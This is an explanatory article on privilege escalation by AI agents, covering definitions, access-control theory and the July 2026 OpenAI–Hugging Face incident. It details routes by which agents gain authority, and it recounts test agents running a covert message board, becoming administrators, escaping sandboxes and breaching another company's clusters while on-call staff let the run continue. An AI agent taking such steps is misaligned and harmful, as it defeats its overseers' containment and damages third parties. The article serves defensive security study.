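# Preventing AI agents from acquiring or escalating their own privileges

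## What privilege escalation by an AI agent means

Privilege escalation means gaining more authority over a computer system than anyone granted. The classic cases come from systems that many people share, such as Unix and Linux. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms, both of which start with a user who has an ordinary account and exploits a software flaw. In horizontal escalation, the user reaches another user's files. In vertical escalation, the user gains the administrator's powers. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running commands or using other software. It can also escalate its privileges, because it chooses its own steps and some of those steps may widen its access. In July 2026, agents being tested at the AI developer OpenAI got past the controls that isolated them from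 the internet and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Writers on agents use the term "privilege escalation" loosely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies in allied countries, uses "privilege compromise" for any agent that gains more access than its function needs, and lists overly broad permissions among the causes. By that standard, a calendar assistant with access to every meeting in a company counts as a privilege compromise even if it never opens one. Preventing escalation requires a narrower definition that specifies an act and the limit it crosses, and researchers disagree about where that limit lies.

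### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Everything else an agent does happens through its harness, the ordinary software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model calling tools in a loop. A user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened, and save the result in a text file. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a call to the email search tool. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then requests the messages that look relevant. The loop continues until the model has written the file and makes no further calls.

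The model has no access of its own and can reach the mailbox only because the harness or the email tool holds a key to it. The emails enter the model's input as text alongside the user's request, so anyone who can email the user can also add text to that input.

### How computers represent authority

Much of the vocabulary for who may do what on a computer goes back to a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It describes a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. The visitor acts for a principal, which is a person, organisation or program in whose name an action takes place or whose information shapes it. Principals have accounts, and organisations often attach permissions to roles instead of to individuals. In the tutorial's airline example,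 a reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings, while boarding staff may also print the passenger list for their own flights.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves an identity to a system. A token usually has a scope, the list of operations that it permits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes credentials from permissions and grants. A permission is one operation on one resource, such as reading the issues in one code repository. A grant is the decision that confers permissions, and a credential lets somebody use them. An agent that finds someone else's key can therefore use permissions that nobody granted to it. The paper defines an agent's effective authority as every operation that the agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within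 its reach.

An agent normally gets its authority either from a user, who delegates some of their own so that the agent can act on their behalf, or from the organisation, which gives the agent its own identity.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. If the sandbox blocks a network connection, requests fail no matter whose key they carry. OpenAI runs many of its models' actions on isolated virtual computers that restrict which code can run and whether it can affect the outside world.

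### Misuse, steering and acquisition

When someone complains that an agent exceeded its authority, the complaint may refer to any of three quite different events.

An agent may misuse authority it already has. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) finds that coding agents given harmless requests take steps that make sense for the goal but that the user never authorized. In one example, three of four coding products destroyed an old settings file. They needed no new permission because they already had access to the developer's files. Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it from context, and it can do damage even if it finishes the task.

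In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had taken another customer off a waiting list in the process (summarised in Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). This was privilege escalation, rather than just misuse, only if the user's own login did not allow such changes.

In a second kind of event, an outsider gets the agent to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. The outsider usually does this through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data, such as the body of an email. The pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept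 usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write some optional output to that file. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two parties and had no way to keep the two kinds separate. A program in that position is called a confused deputy, because it can be led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy favoured fixing this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and give access to it. The user would then have had to supply a ticket for the output file, and could not have directed the output to the billing file without a ticket for it.

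An agent can easily be led to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ji and colleagues set up a household system in which a third-party search agent had no access to the smart lock. Following hidden instructions, the search agent messaged the agent that had access, which then unlocked the door. Such cases can be hard to spot afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker using a procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

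The term "escalation by an agent" best fits the remaining case, acquisition, in which the agent itself obtains authority it did not have while carrying out its task. It may pick up a credential that somebody left within its reach, edit the settings that limit it, or find a gap in its sandbox. This can happen with no outsider involved and when the user has asked for nothing unusual. Acquisition violates a norm stated in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), that an agent should infer helpful steps but "should not invent new authority". The survey acknowledges that this line is difficult to draw because so much useful work depends on interpreting vague requests.

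Misuse of existing permissions, steering by an outsider, and privilege escalation can overlap, as when an outsider's message leads an agent to look for a key. Distinguishing them is still useful because they have different remedies. Narrower permissions limit what an agent can misuse, and a record of whose text reached the model helps against steering. Neither is enough if the agent can read an administrator's key or rewrite its own limits.

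### Two definitions and one typing error

Two papers from 2026 try to say exactly when an action counts as escalation, and they draw the line in different places.

Ji and colleagues say that an agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside the minimal set that fulfils the user's request. An action is either a tool call, including its particular arguments, or a message to another agent.

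*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) counts an action as privilege escalation if any principal whose information influenced it lacks permission for it at the moment the agent issues it. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status taken from a report by Ben. Both have influenced the update, so the agent may make it only if Ava and Ben each have permission to do so.

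Suppose a system administrator asks an agent to correct a typo in a document. While doing this, the agent finds an administrator key and uses it to change a server. Correcting a typo does not require changing a server, so the action falls outside T(q) and is escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition. It is not escalation under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition, because only the administrator influenced the action and administrators may change servers. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that, under their definition, even an adversary does not escalate by using authority the adversary already holds.

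Small differences in the story change the verdicts, and one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios reverses them. In it, a user outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs.

| What happens | Ji and colleagues (measured against the task) | Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (measured against the principals) |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator asks for a typing correction; the agent also changes a server | Escalation | No escalation |
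| The same, but the user has no rights over servers | Escalation | Escalation |
| The user is an administrator, but text by a contractor without server rights helped bring the change about | Escalation | Escalation |
| A user without rights over the firewall logs asks for a patch and for the removal of the logs | No escalation, on the letter of the definition | Escalation |

Ji and colleagues would probably disagree with the result their formula gives in the last row. In their own smart-home tests, a guest who gets the agent to open the front door counts as having escalated privileges. But the formula measures escalation against the request and ignores who made it.

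A system that applies the task-based definition before an agent acts would need to know T(q). Ji and colleagues call this set "oracle-defined" and say that it is often unknown in advance. There may also be more than one such set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found that the least sufficient set of permissions was not unique for 3.2% of Google tasks and for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services. The competing sets always allowed different operations, so choosing among them is a security decision, and no standard rule exists for making it.

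The principal-based definition requires a complete record of whose information influenced the action, along with each person's current permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the model's input cannot supply this. Suppose the model sees identical text and the user makes the same request in two runs, but a colleague with the necessary permission wrote the text in one run and an attacker without it wrote the text in the other. A deterministic rule based only on the text and the request must give the same result in both runs, so it either allows an unauthorised action or refuses a legitimate one. Authorship has to come from records outside the model, and those can be misleading. If a trusted colleague pastes an attacker's paragraph into a new document and the system lists only the colleague as its author, the record omits the attacker. Authorship records can also miss the influence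 of a relay that passes on one message and withholds another, because the relay wrote neither.

The principal-based definition is useful for prevention because a check can use the permissions an organisation already keeps, without assuming anything about how the model behaves. It is weakest when the person who gives the task is allowed to do almost anything, because it then rules out almost nothing in the situation where a stray action can do most harm. It also does not distinguish between original permissions and changed ones. If an agent has raised somebody's role, later actions under the new role pass the check, and only the change itself could count as escalation.

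An organisation could close part of this gap by giving the agent its own identity, with narrower rights than the user's. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt allow agents as well as users to be principals. If the record listed the agent among those who influenced the server change, the change would then count as escalation, because the agent has no permission to make it.

The task-based definition covers the administrator's stray agent, but the defence built on it has a different gap. Ji and colleagues assume that agents do not escalate "unless prompted by external adversarial input". Their system, which checks information flows between agents and tools against a set of policies, is therefore not designed to stop an agent that takes a key without such prompting, even though their definition counts this as escalation. Conflux does constrain such an agent, because it allows an action only if everyone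 recorded as influencing it has permission, but the agent can still do anything those people are all permitted to do.

### Least privilege when nobody knows the steps

The task-based definition is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error to what the program could access. The rule also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. It is attractive for agents because these benefits don't depend on knowing why a program went wrong. Under least privilege, the agent correcting the typing error would have had write access to one document and no access to an administrator key.

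Organisations seldom limit even ordinary software to the privileges it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts and other identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

Permissions are harder to define for an agent than for a phone app. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can check that list against the code. An agent has no such code, because its task comes from the user's instructions, which change. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a project's tracker to report that the work is done. The agent should be able to access that page and write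 in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. Wiping the agent's context and starting again would be safe but would discard its work. If the agent continues instead, its new permissions have to be drawn up when its context may already contain text from strangers.

Credentials are broad by comparison. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. A request to summarise the open issues in one repository needs only two tools, both read-only. The user could issue a narrower token, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after may involve a different repository. The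 agent may also discover halfway through a task that it requires something nobody foresaw. Whoever sets the permissions beforehand has to guess what the agent will need, and is tempted to grant too much to avoid interruptions.

Models also make mistakes when they guess which permissions a task needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a test by Yan and colleagues in which coding agents frequently left out permissions that a task needed and included ones that it didn't. Missing permissions stop the work, while unnecessary ones give the agent more authority than the task requires, so a general instruction to be stricter or more generous would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

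*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent's authority at several levels: which tools it can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has picked, which recipient, file or amount the call names, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. For example, a task may justify using an email tool but not sending a message to the address in the call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that permissions should last only as long as the current task intent, not for the life of a session or sandbox. Longer-lasting permissions call for caution because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker can exploit stale approvals when a system checks permissions only at start-up.

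Even a short, up-to-date list of permissions can understate what an agent is able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this by asking whether there was any way an imaginary user, O'Hara, could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the list of users with access to the file, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. The reachable authority of a user or an agent is everything it could come to do with its present rights, including rights to change rights. An agent that can read a single folder and edit its own role has very few permissions, but it may be a few steps from controlling the whole system.

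## How an agent can come to hold more authority than it was given

In the smart-home tests by Ji and colleagues, the agent had two sensitive tools for the front door, one that opened it and one that granted a person access to it. Opening the door uses authority once, but granting access changes who can open the door from then on, even if the agent never runs again.

Administrators change access permissions every day, so computer systems offer many operations for doing it. An agent that can use one of these operations may be able to expand its own authority. It could also exploit a software flaw, as in the classic cases on shared computers, but it often doesn't need to, because at least five routes to extra authority use only functions working as intended.

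### Five routes that need no software flaw

An agent that can read files, messages or tool output may find and use a credential that somebody left there. Agents often reuse credentials that turn up in their context, memory or tool responses, even when nobody meant to forward them, according to Sotiropoulos (2026) in *Agentic Security*. No permission changes, but the agent now acts under another identity and can do whatever that identity can do. The account's owner or the service's administrator should have decided whether the agent could have the credential. The service's log records a valid login by the usual owner and may not show that an agent was involved. An investigator would have to search the harness's records for the moment the agent read the credential and match it to the login.

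An agent that manages cloud servers or code repositories may have permission to create accounts, keys or tokens because it sometimes needs them for its work. A key it makes for itself may allow nothing new at first, but it can let the agent keep its authority for longer, since the key may still work after the task ends or after someone withdraws the original credential. If the agent can also choose the new key's permissions, it may end up with broader ones. That choice belongs to the people who administer identities. Their system normally logs the key's creation under the agent's name, which makes a new key easier to spot than one the agent found, but later actions taken with the key are logged under the new identity. If the agent opens an account with an outside company, its organisation may have no record beyond some web traffic.

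Some agents can edit the settings that define their permissions. A coding agent's settings may sit in the same folder as the code it works on, so ordinary write access is enough to change them. The agent's later actions then pass every check, because the checks use the new settings. Whoever deployed the agent should have decided whether to change its permissions. The main evidence is the edit itself, which may be one changed line among hundreds. A log of refused requests won't help, because the system refused nothing. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on agents and classed one, against the coding agent Amp, as a failure of tamper resistance, meaning that an attacker could influence a part of the system that its security depends on.

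An agent can also gain authority without changing its own permissions, by starting a tool or sub-agent that has wider ones. If the sub-agent runs under an administrator's account, or in a looser sandbox than its parent, the parent can do things through it that the parent could not do directly. Whoever gave the sub-agent its permissions should also have decided who may use them. Nobody had made that decision for Hardy's compiler, so a user could get it to overwrite the billing file. The affected system logs the sub-agent's name, so the action cannot be traced to the parent unless the harness records which agent started which, and with what instructions.

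Finally, an agent can ask a person or an authorisation server for a broader scope. If the request is approved, the agent holds a genuine grant. This is escalation in substance if the approver lacks authority over the resource or the agent has misdescribed what it wants, but not if the approver has that authority and understands the request. A server that approves every well-formed request creates a different problem, because no one decides whether the agent should have the access. Requests leave the best record of the five routes, often including the scope, the time and the approver's name, but that record can prove only that somebody agreed, not that they understood the request.

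### How OWASP's list covers these routes

OWASP (2025), a non-profit security project known for its lists of common software risks, drew on more than 100 experts for its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse, is the closest to the five routes. The list's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links this entry to leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. A release-candidate definition in Sotiropoulos's slides adds cached credentials, inherited roles and unintentionally delegated scopes.

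In the slides' example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings. During a handoff the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

The entry covers found credentials and over-privileged sub-agents well, and its mention of delegated scopes covers some problems with requests. The release-candidate definition does not mention an agent that creates a key for itself or edits its own permission settings. *OWASP ASI03*, a glossary page from the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes the creation of false identities such as "Admin Helper" under the same heading, but in that case an attacker registers the identity to inherit other agents' trust.

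OWASP covers self-directed behaviour in a separate entry, its tenth, called Rogue Agents. That entry concerns agents that depart from their purpose because of repeated injections, behavioural drift or a compromised component. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with a coding agent at Replit that deleted a production database, which, as described, was misuse of access the agent already had. An agent that finds a key and uses it on its own initiative therefore falls partly under Rogue Agents, for its behaviour, and partly under the earlier entry, for the access it gains.

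Ji and colleagues classify escalation by how the hostile influence reaches the agent: through the user's request, a tool's results, a poisoned database that the agent consults, a message from another agent, or an untrustworthy third-party agent. These categories don't describe how the agent's access changed, which is often more useful to classify when the goal is prevention. For example, removing an agent's permission to create keys closes that route whether the idea came from an attacker or from the agent.

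OWASP also keeps an older list for applications built on language models. Its "excessive agency" entry concerns what a model can do through its tools and extensions. The 2026 edition moved that entry from sixth place to third, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026).

### Direct and reachable authority

An agent can combine these routes. It might ask for permission to create tokens, create one, and then start a sub-agent that uses it. Someone who reviews the agent's permissions one at a time could approve each of them without noticing what they allow together.

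*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives a formal model for reasoning about such chains. The model centers on an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Subjects are active things, such as users and running programs, and objects are what they act on, such as files. Every subject is also an object, since one program may have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights the row's subject has over the column's object.

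The model adds a fixed set of commands for changing the table. A command first checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a series of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one of the paper's examples, two processes, Sam and Joe, start with no rights and no files. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and automatically becomes their owner. The commands let an owner grant other rights to a file, so Sam gives Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data. Inspecting the initial table alone would not have revealed that Joe could gain these rights.

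A smaller case has one agent and three objects: a file of notes, a payroll file, and the list that determines who can access the payroll file.

| | Notes | Payroll | Payroll access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | none | edit |

Suppose the only rule for changing rights is that anyone who may edit the payroll access list may give any user, including themselves, the right to read or write Payroll.

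The agent's direct authority is whatever its row contains now:

R₀ = {read Notes, edit the list}

To compute its reachable authority, apply every rule whose conditions the agent meets, add the resulting rights, and repeat until nothing new appears:

R₁ = R₀ ∪ {read Payroll, write Payroll}

R₂ = R₁

The calculation stops there, with the agent holding two rights and able to reach four. It can never write to Notes, because the only rule concerns Payroll. An auditor who asks which agents can read Payroll today will correctly be told that none can, even though this agent is one edit away from being able to.

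Small changes to the set-up can greatly change the agent's reachable authority. If the agent could not edit the list, its reachable authority would be the same as its direct authority, which is to read Notes. If the list also governed access to Notes, the agent could reach every right in the example. If Notes contained an administrator's password, the agent's row would look the same, but the agent could also use the rights in the administrator's row.

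Each of the five routes can be described in terms of the matrix. Creating an account adds a row that the agent controls, and editing settings adds rights to the agent's own row. An agent that uses a key it found acts from somebody else's row, and an agent that uses a privileged sub-agent gets the subject of another row to act for it. When an agent's request for a right is granted, another person or program enters that right in the matrix.

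When an agent can request rights, what it can reach depends on whether the analysis includes the person who approves its requests. Harrison and colleagues noticed a similar problem with owners, who can give away rights to their own files, so a naive test would call almost every system unsafe. They suggested removing the "reliable" subjects from the matrix before running the test. If the approver stays in the matrix, the agent can reach everything the approver could grant. It is worth also computing the result with the approver removed as reliable, though that result holds only as long as the approver never approves something by mistake.

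### Why no general test exists

In the toy example, anyone can work out what the agent could reach. Harrison and colleagues asked whether some procedure could do this for every system their model describes. In their terms, a command leaks a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that lacked it, and a starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. A leak can be harmless, since any useful system has to let people share things. The question matters for rights that are supposed to stay where they are.

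"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that whether a right could leak is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every set of commands and every starting access matrix.

The proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of instructions that depend on the machine's current state. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter a designated final state.

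Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the Turing machine's tape by a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol written in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's state is stored the same way, at the subject for the cell the head is reading. Each of the machine's instructions becomes one command. For example, an instruction might make the machine write Y, move left and enter state p when it reads X in state q. The matching command checks for q and X at the current subject, deletes both, enters Y there, and enters p at the subject to the left. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

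The matrix goes through the same steps as the machine, so the right that stands for the final state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state. A general test for leaks would therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

This result concerns whether a right can turn up in any new cell. An organisation would more often want to know whether a particular agent can get a particular right to a particular object. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that this narrower question is also undecidable. They also corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main theorem.

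Restrictions can make the question answerable. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one basic operation. In such a system, no command can both create an object and put rights on it, so creating many objects is no more useful for producing a leak than creating one subject. This limits how far the algorithm must search. Tripunitara and Li found that the proof wrongly ignored deletions, but they repaired it and the conclusion stands. The restriction is too severe for real use. Even the 1976 paper's sketch of Unix breaks it, because creating a file takes two operations, one to make the file and one to record its owner.

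Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states. But even with only 10 subjects, 100 objects and 5 kinds of right, the matrix has 5,000 yes-or-no entries and therefore 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that this case is complete for polynomial space, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

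They warned against reading too much into the theorem, which leaves open the possibility of proving a particular system safe. Tripunitara and Li give a simple example. Alice owns a file, but nobody has the right to read any file. The only command that grants a read right requires the giver to have that right already. Since nobody starts with one, nobody will ever be able to read a file, however many files and users the other commands create.

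### Take-grant, where the answer comes quickly

Other researchers responded to the undecidability result by fixing the rules for changing rights in advance. In 1977 Lipton and Snyder published a fast test for one such system, the take-grant model. The model draws subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives it four rules:

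- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right which that thing holds.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject itself holds.
- Create: a subject can make a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it holds.

Under these rules, if one subject has a take or grant right over another, rights can pass in both directions when the two cooperate. A coordinating agent can therefore gain rights from a sub-agent even if it may only grant rights to the sub-agent, not take them. Suppose the sub-agent can write to a database. The coordinator creates a new object, over which it has both take and grant rights, and gives the sub-agent the grant right over that object. The sub-agent then grants its write right to the object, and the coordinator takes that right from the object.

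Because of this, the test doesn't need to try sequences of commands. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, uses the term "island" for a group of subjects joined by take or grant arrows pointing in either direction. Every member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. If the graph contains only subjects, an agent can therefore obtain a right exactly when another member of its island holds it. Passive objects complicate the test because they can't act and the direction of the arrows around them matters, but the test is still a search for a suitable path. It takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create new objects without limit.

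The test assumes the worst case, in which everyone cooperates. This is a reasonable starting point for a group of agents that might all read the same malicious text, but it may be too pessimistic for people. Snyder also studied theft, in which a subject obtains a right that no original owner grants. An active thief can do this exactly when it can acquire the take right over someone who has the right it wants. The owner may still contribute, for example if it is tricked into granting a different right that helps the thief. Snyder also worked out how many subjects must act before a given right can move. An organisation could use that number to distinguish access that an agent can gain alone from access that requires a second party's help.

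Take-grant also shows why keys in files are troublesome. Bishop points out that a capability, Hardy's unforgeable ticket, is both a permission and a piece of information. Systems that rely on capabilities normally keep them where ordinary programs can't read them. Passwords and tokens are also information that confers authority, but they often sit in ordinary text. If an agent can read a file that contains a key, it effectively has a take right over the key's owner. An analysis that treats this as only a right to read will leave out the take arrow and may put the agent in the wrong island.

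### Restricting how rights can change

Undecidability arises when designers can combine creation with arbitrary commands that check and alter several cells at once. Creation alone does not cause it, since take-grant also allows unlimited creation and still has a fast test. A designer who wants to know what an agent could reach should therefore keep the rules for changing rights few, fixed and simple. Such rules are less flexible. Take-grant, for instance, cannot let a subject use a right while forbidding it to pass that right along a grant arrow.

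The rule in the Alice example is useful for agents because if a subject can pass on only rights it already holds, no chain of delegation can produce authority that was absent at the start. Agents in a group may still share their existing rights with one another, so the rule works best when no member starts with much authority. Removing every right to edit permission lists prevents agents from changing permissions that way, and permission ceilings limit the damage if someone grants an agent such a right anyway.

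Agents make privilege escalation harder to analyse because their permissions have to follow the task. If a language model writes a new policy for every request, there is no fixed set of commands to analyse, and each new policy may interact with earlier ones. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that permit formal reasoning, so that software can work out how a proposed policy would change the agent's overall privilege before it takes effect. They present this as an open research problem.

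Even a fast and correct test covers only the rights and rules included in the model. It misses the access that a forgotten password gives and the actions that a sandbox flaw allows if the model leaves them out.

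## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

As of September 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had identified from its models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Both companies published accounts detailed enough to trace the agents' access almost hour by hour.

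### The test and its shared package service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software to attack, and the agent succeeds by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The models were also less likely than usual to refuse such work, according to OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The research model carried out most of the actions described below.

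Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another. Because agents often need to install software packages, the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, many sandboxes logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. An agent could therefore read what another agent had written there, and a login did not show which agent was acting.

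### Administrator access in June

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt wrote a file to the service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They did not need to exploit a software flaw to do this, because their shared credential let them write to the service. By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through it.

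Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI says that when Artifactory broke down in July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that on 11 June OpenAI had started training the persistent research model, which could read what earlier agents had left on the board.

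On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. Three days later they were running their own commands on the service through plugins they had installed.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert when something in the research network was systematically probing for open connections. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

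This missed signal is the hardest to excuse. The late-May team had seen one agent misbehaving in a training run, but the June responders correctly understood that agents were working together outside their sandboxes, just one day after those agents became administrators. The alert may have looked less serious than it was because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test can appear to be doing its job.

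The agents kept their administrator access for more than a week. Responders discovered it after the agents overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, they found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar repositories and the command-running plugins. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests they could make. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

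These repairs addressed the flaw and the credential but not the setup that had made them dangerous. Sandboxes without internet access could still connect to a service that had it, and the rebuilt service still let agents create folders without logging in. The agents' first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but a later one succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

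### From the internet to Hugging Face's clusters

Later that day an agent started a new message board by writing messages as folder names. On 9 July two agents separately gained root access (full control) on the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out through Artifactory instead, using another flaw.

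Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym. The table tracks their access from that point, using OpenAI's times in UTC. A worker here is a program that processes datasets users upload, a node is a machine that runs workers, and a cluster is a group of nodes managed together.

| When | Access gained | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | Running code in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting | The application needed no login and could be exploited |
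| 9 July, 18:14 | A user's account at a storage provider that OpenAI does not name | The credential was in a public archive |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 Hugging Face user credentials, all with write access | They were exposed in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Secrets held by a Hugging Face production worker | A flaw in how workers read datasets |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Running commands on a worker | A second flaw in dataset processing |
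| 11 July, evening | Root on a production node | The worker's permissions led to a more privileged program |
| Around midnight | A view of a whole cluster equivalent to an administrator's, but read-only | The worker's account could read a stored credential |
| 12 July, early morning | Creating programs in connected clusters, one of them with control of its host | Access obtained through the compromised workers |
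| 12 July, 22:59 | Hugging Face's private company network | A key stored among the cluster's secrets |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Four private code repositories | A stored key, used from inside that network |

One agent found the 14 user credentials without having to break into anything. It checked that they worked and posted them to the message board, so agents in other evaluations could use them too. In take-grant terms, the board joined hundreds of supposedly separate agents into nearly a single island.

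The agents got onto the workers through the two flaws in dataset processing, then advanced mostly by using permissions and secrets already within a worker's reach. Through these, a program meant to read uploaded datasets had access to entire clusters. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level and host-level access across several clusters. By the end they had run code on 41 production workers and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services and internal messaging. This was privilege escalation under both definitions, because the task did not require the access and nobody at OpenAI had authority over Hugging Face's servers to give them.

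The agents did much less damage than their access allowed. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took from 9 to 13 July. According to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related test. Most of the actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that whenever an agent sent a cloud service a destructive command, it asked the service only to simulate the result. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and checked that its published software was clean.

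### How the companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals from a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. By then the agents had been moving through its clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run from end to end by AI agents and said the company could not identify the model behind them. During the investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyse the logs because these were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

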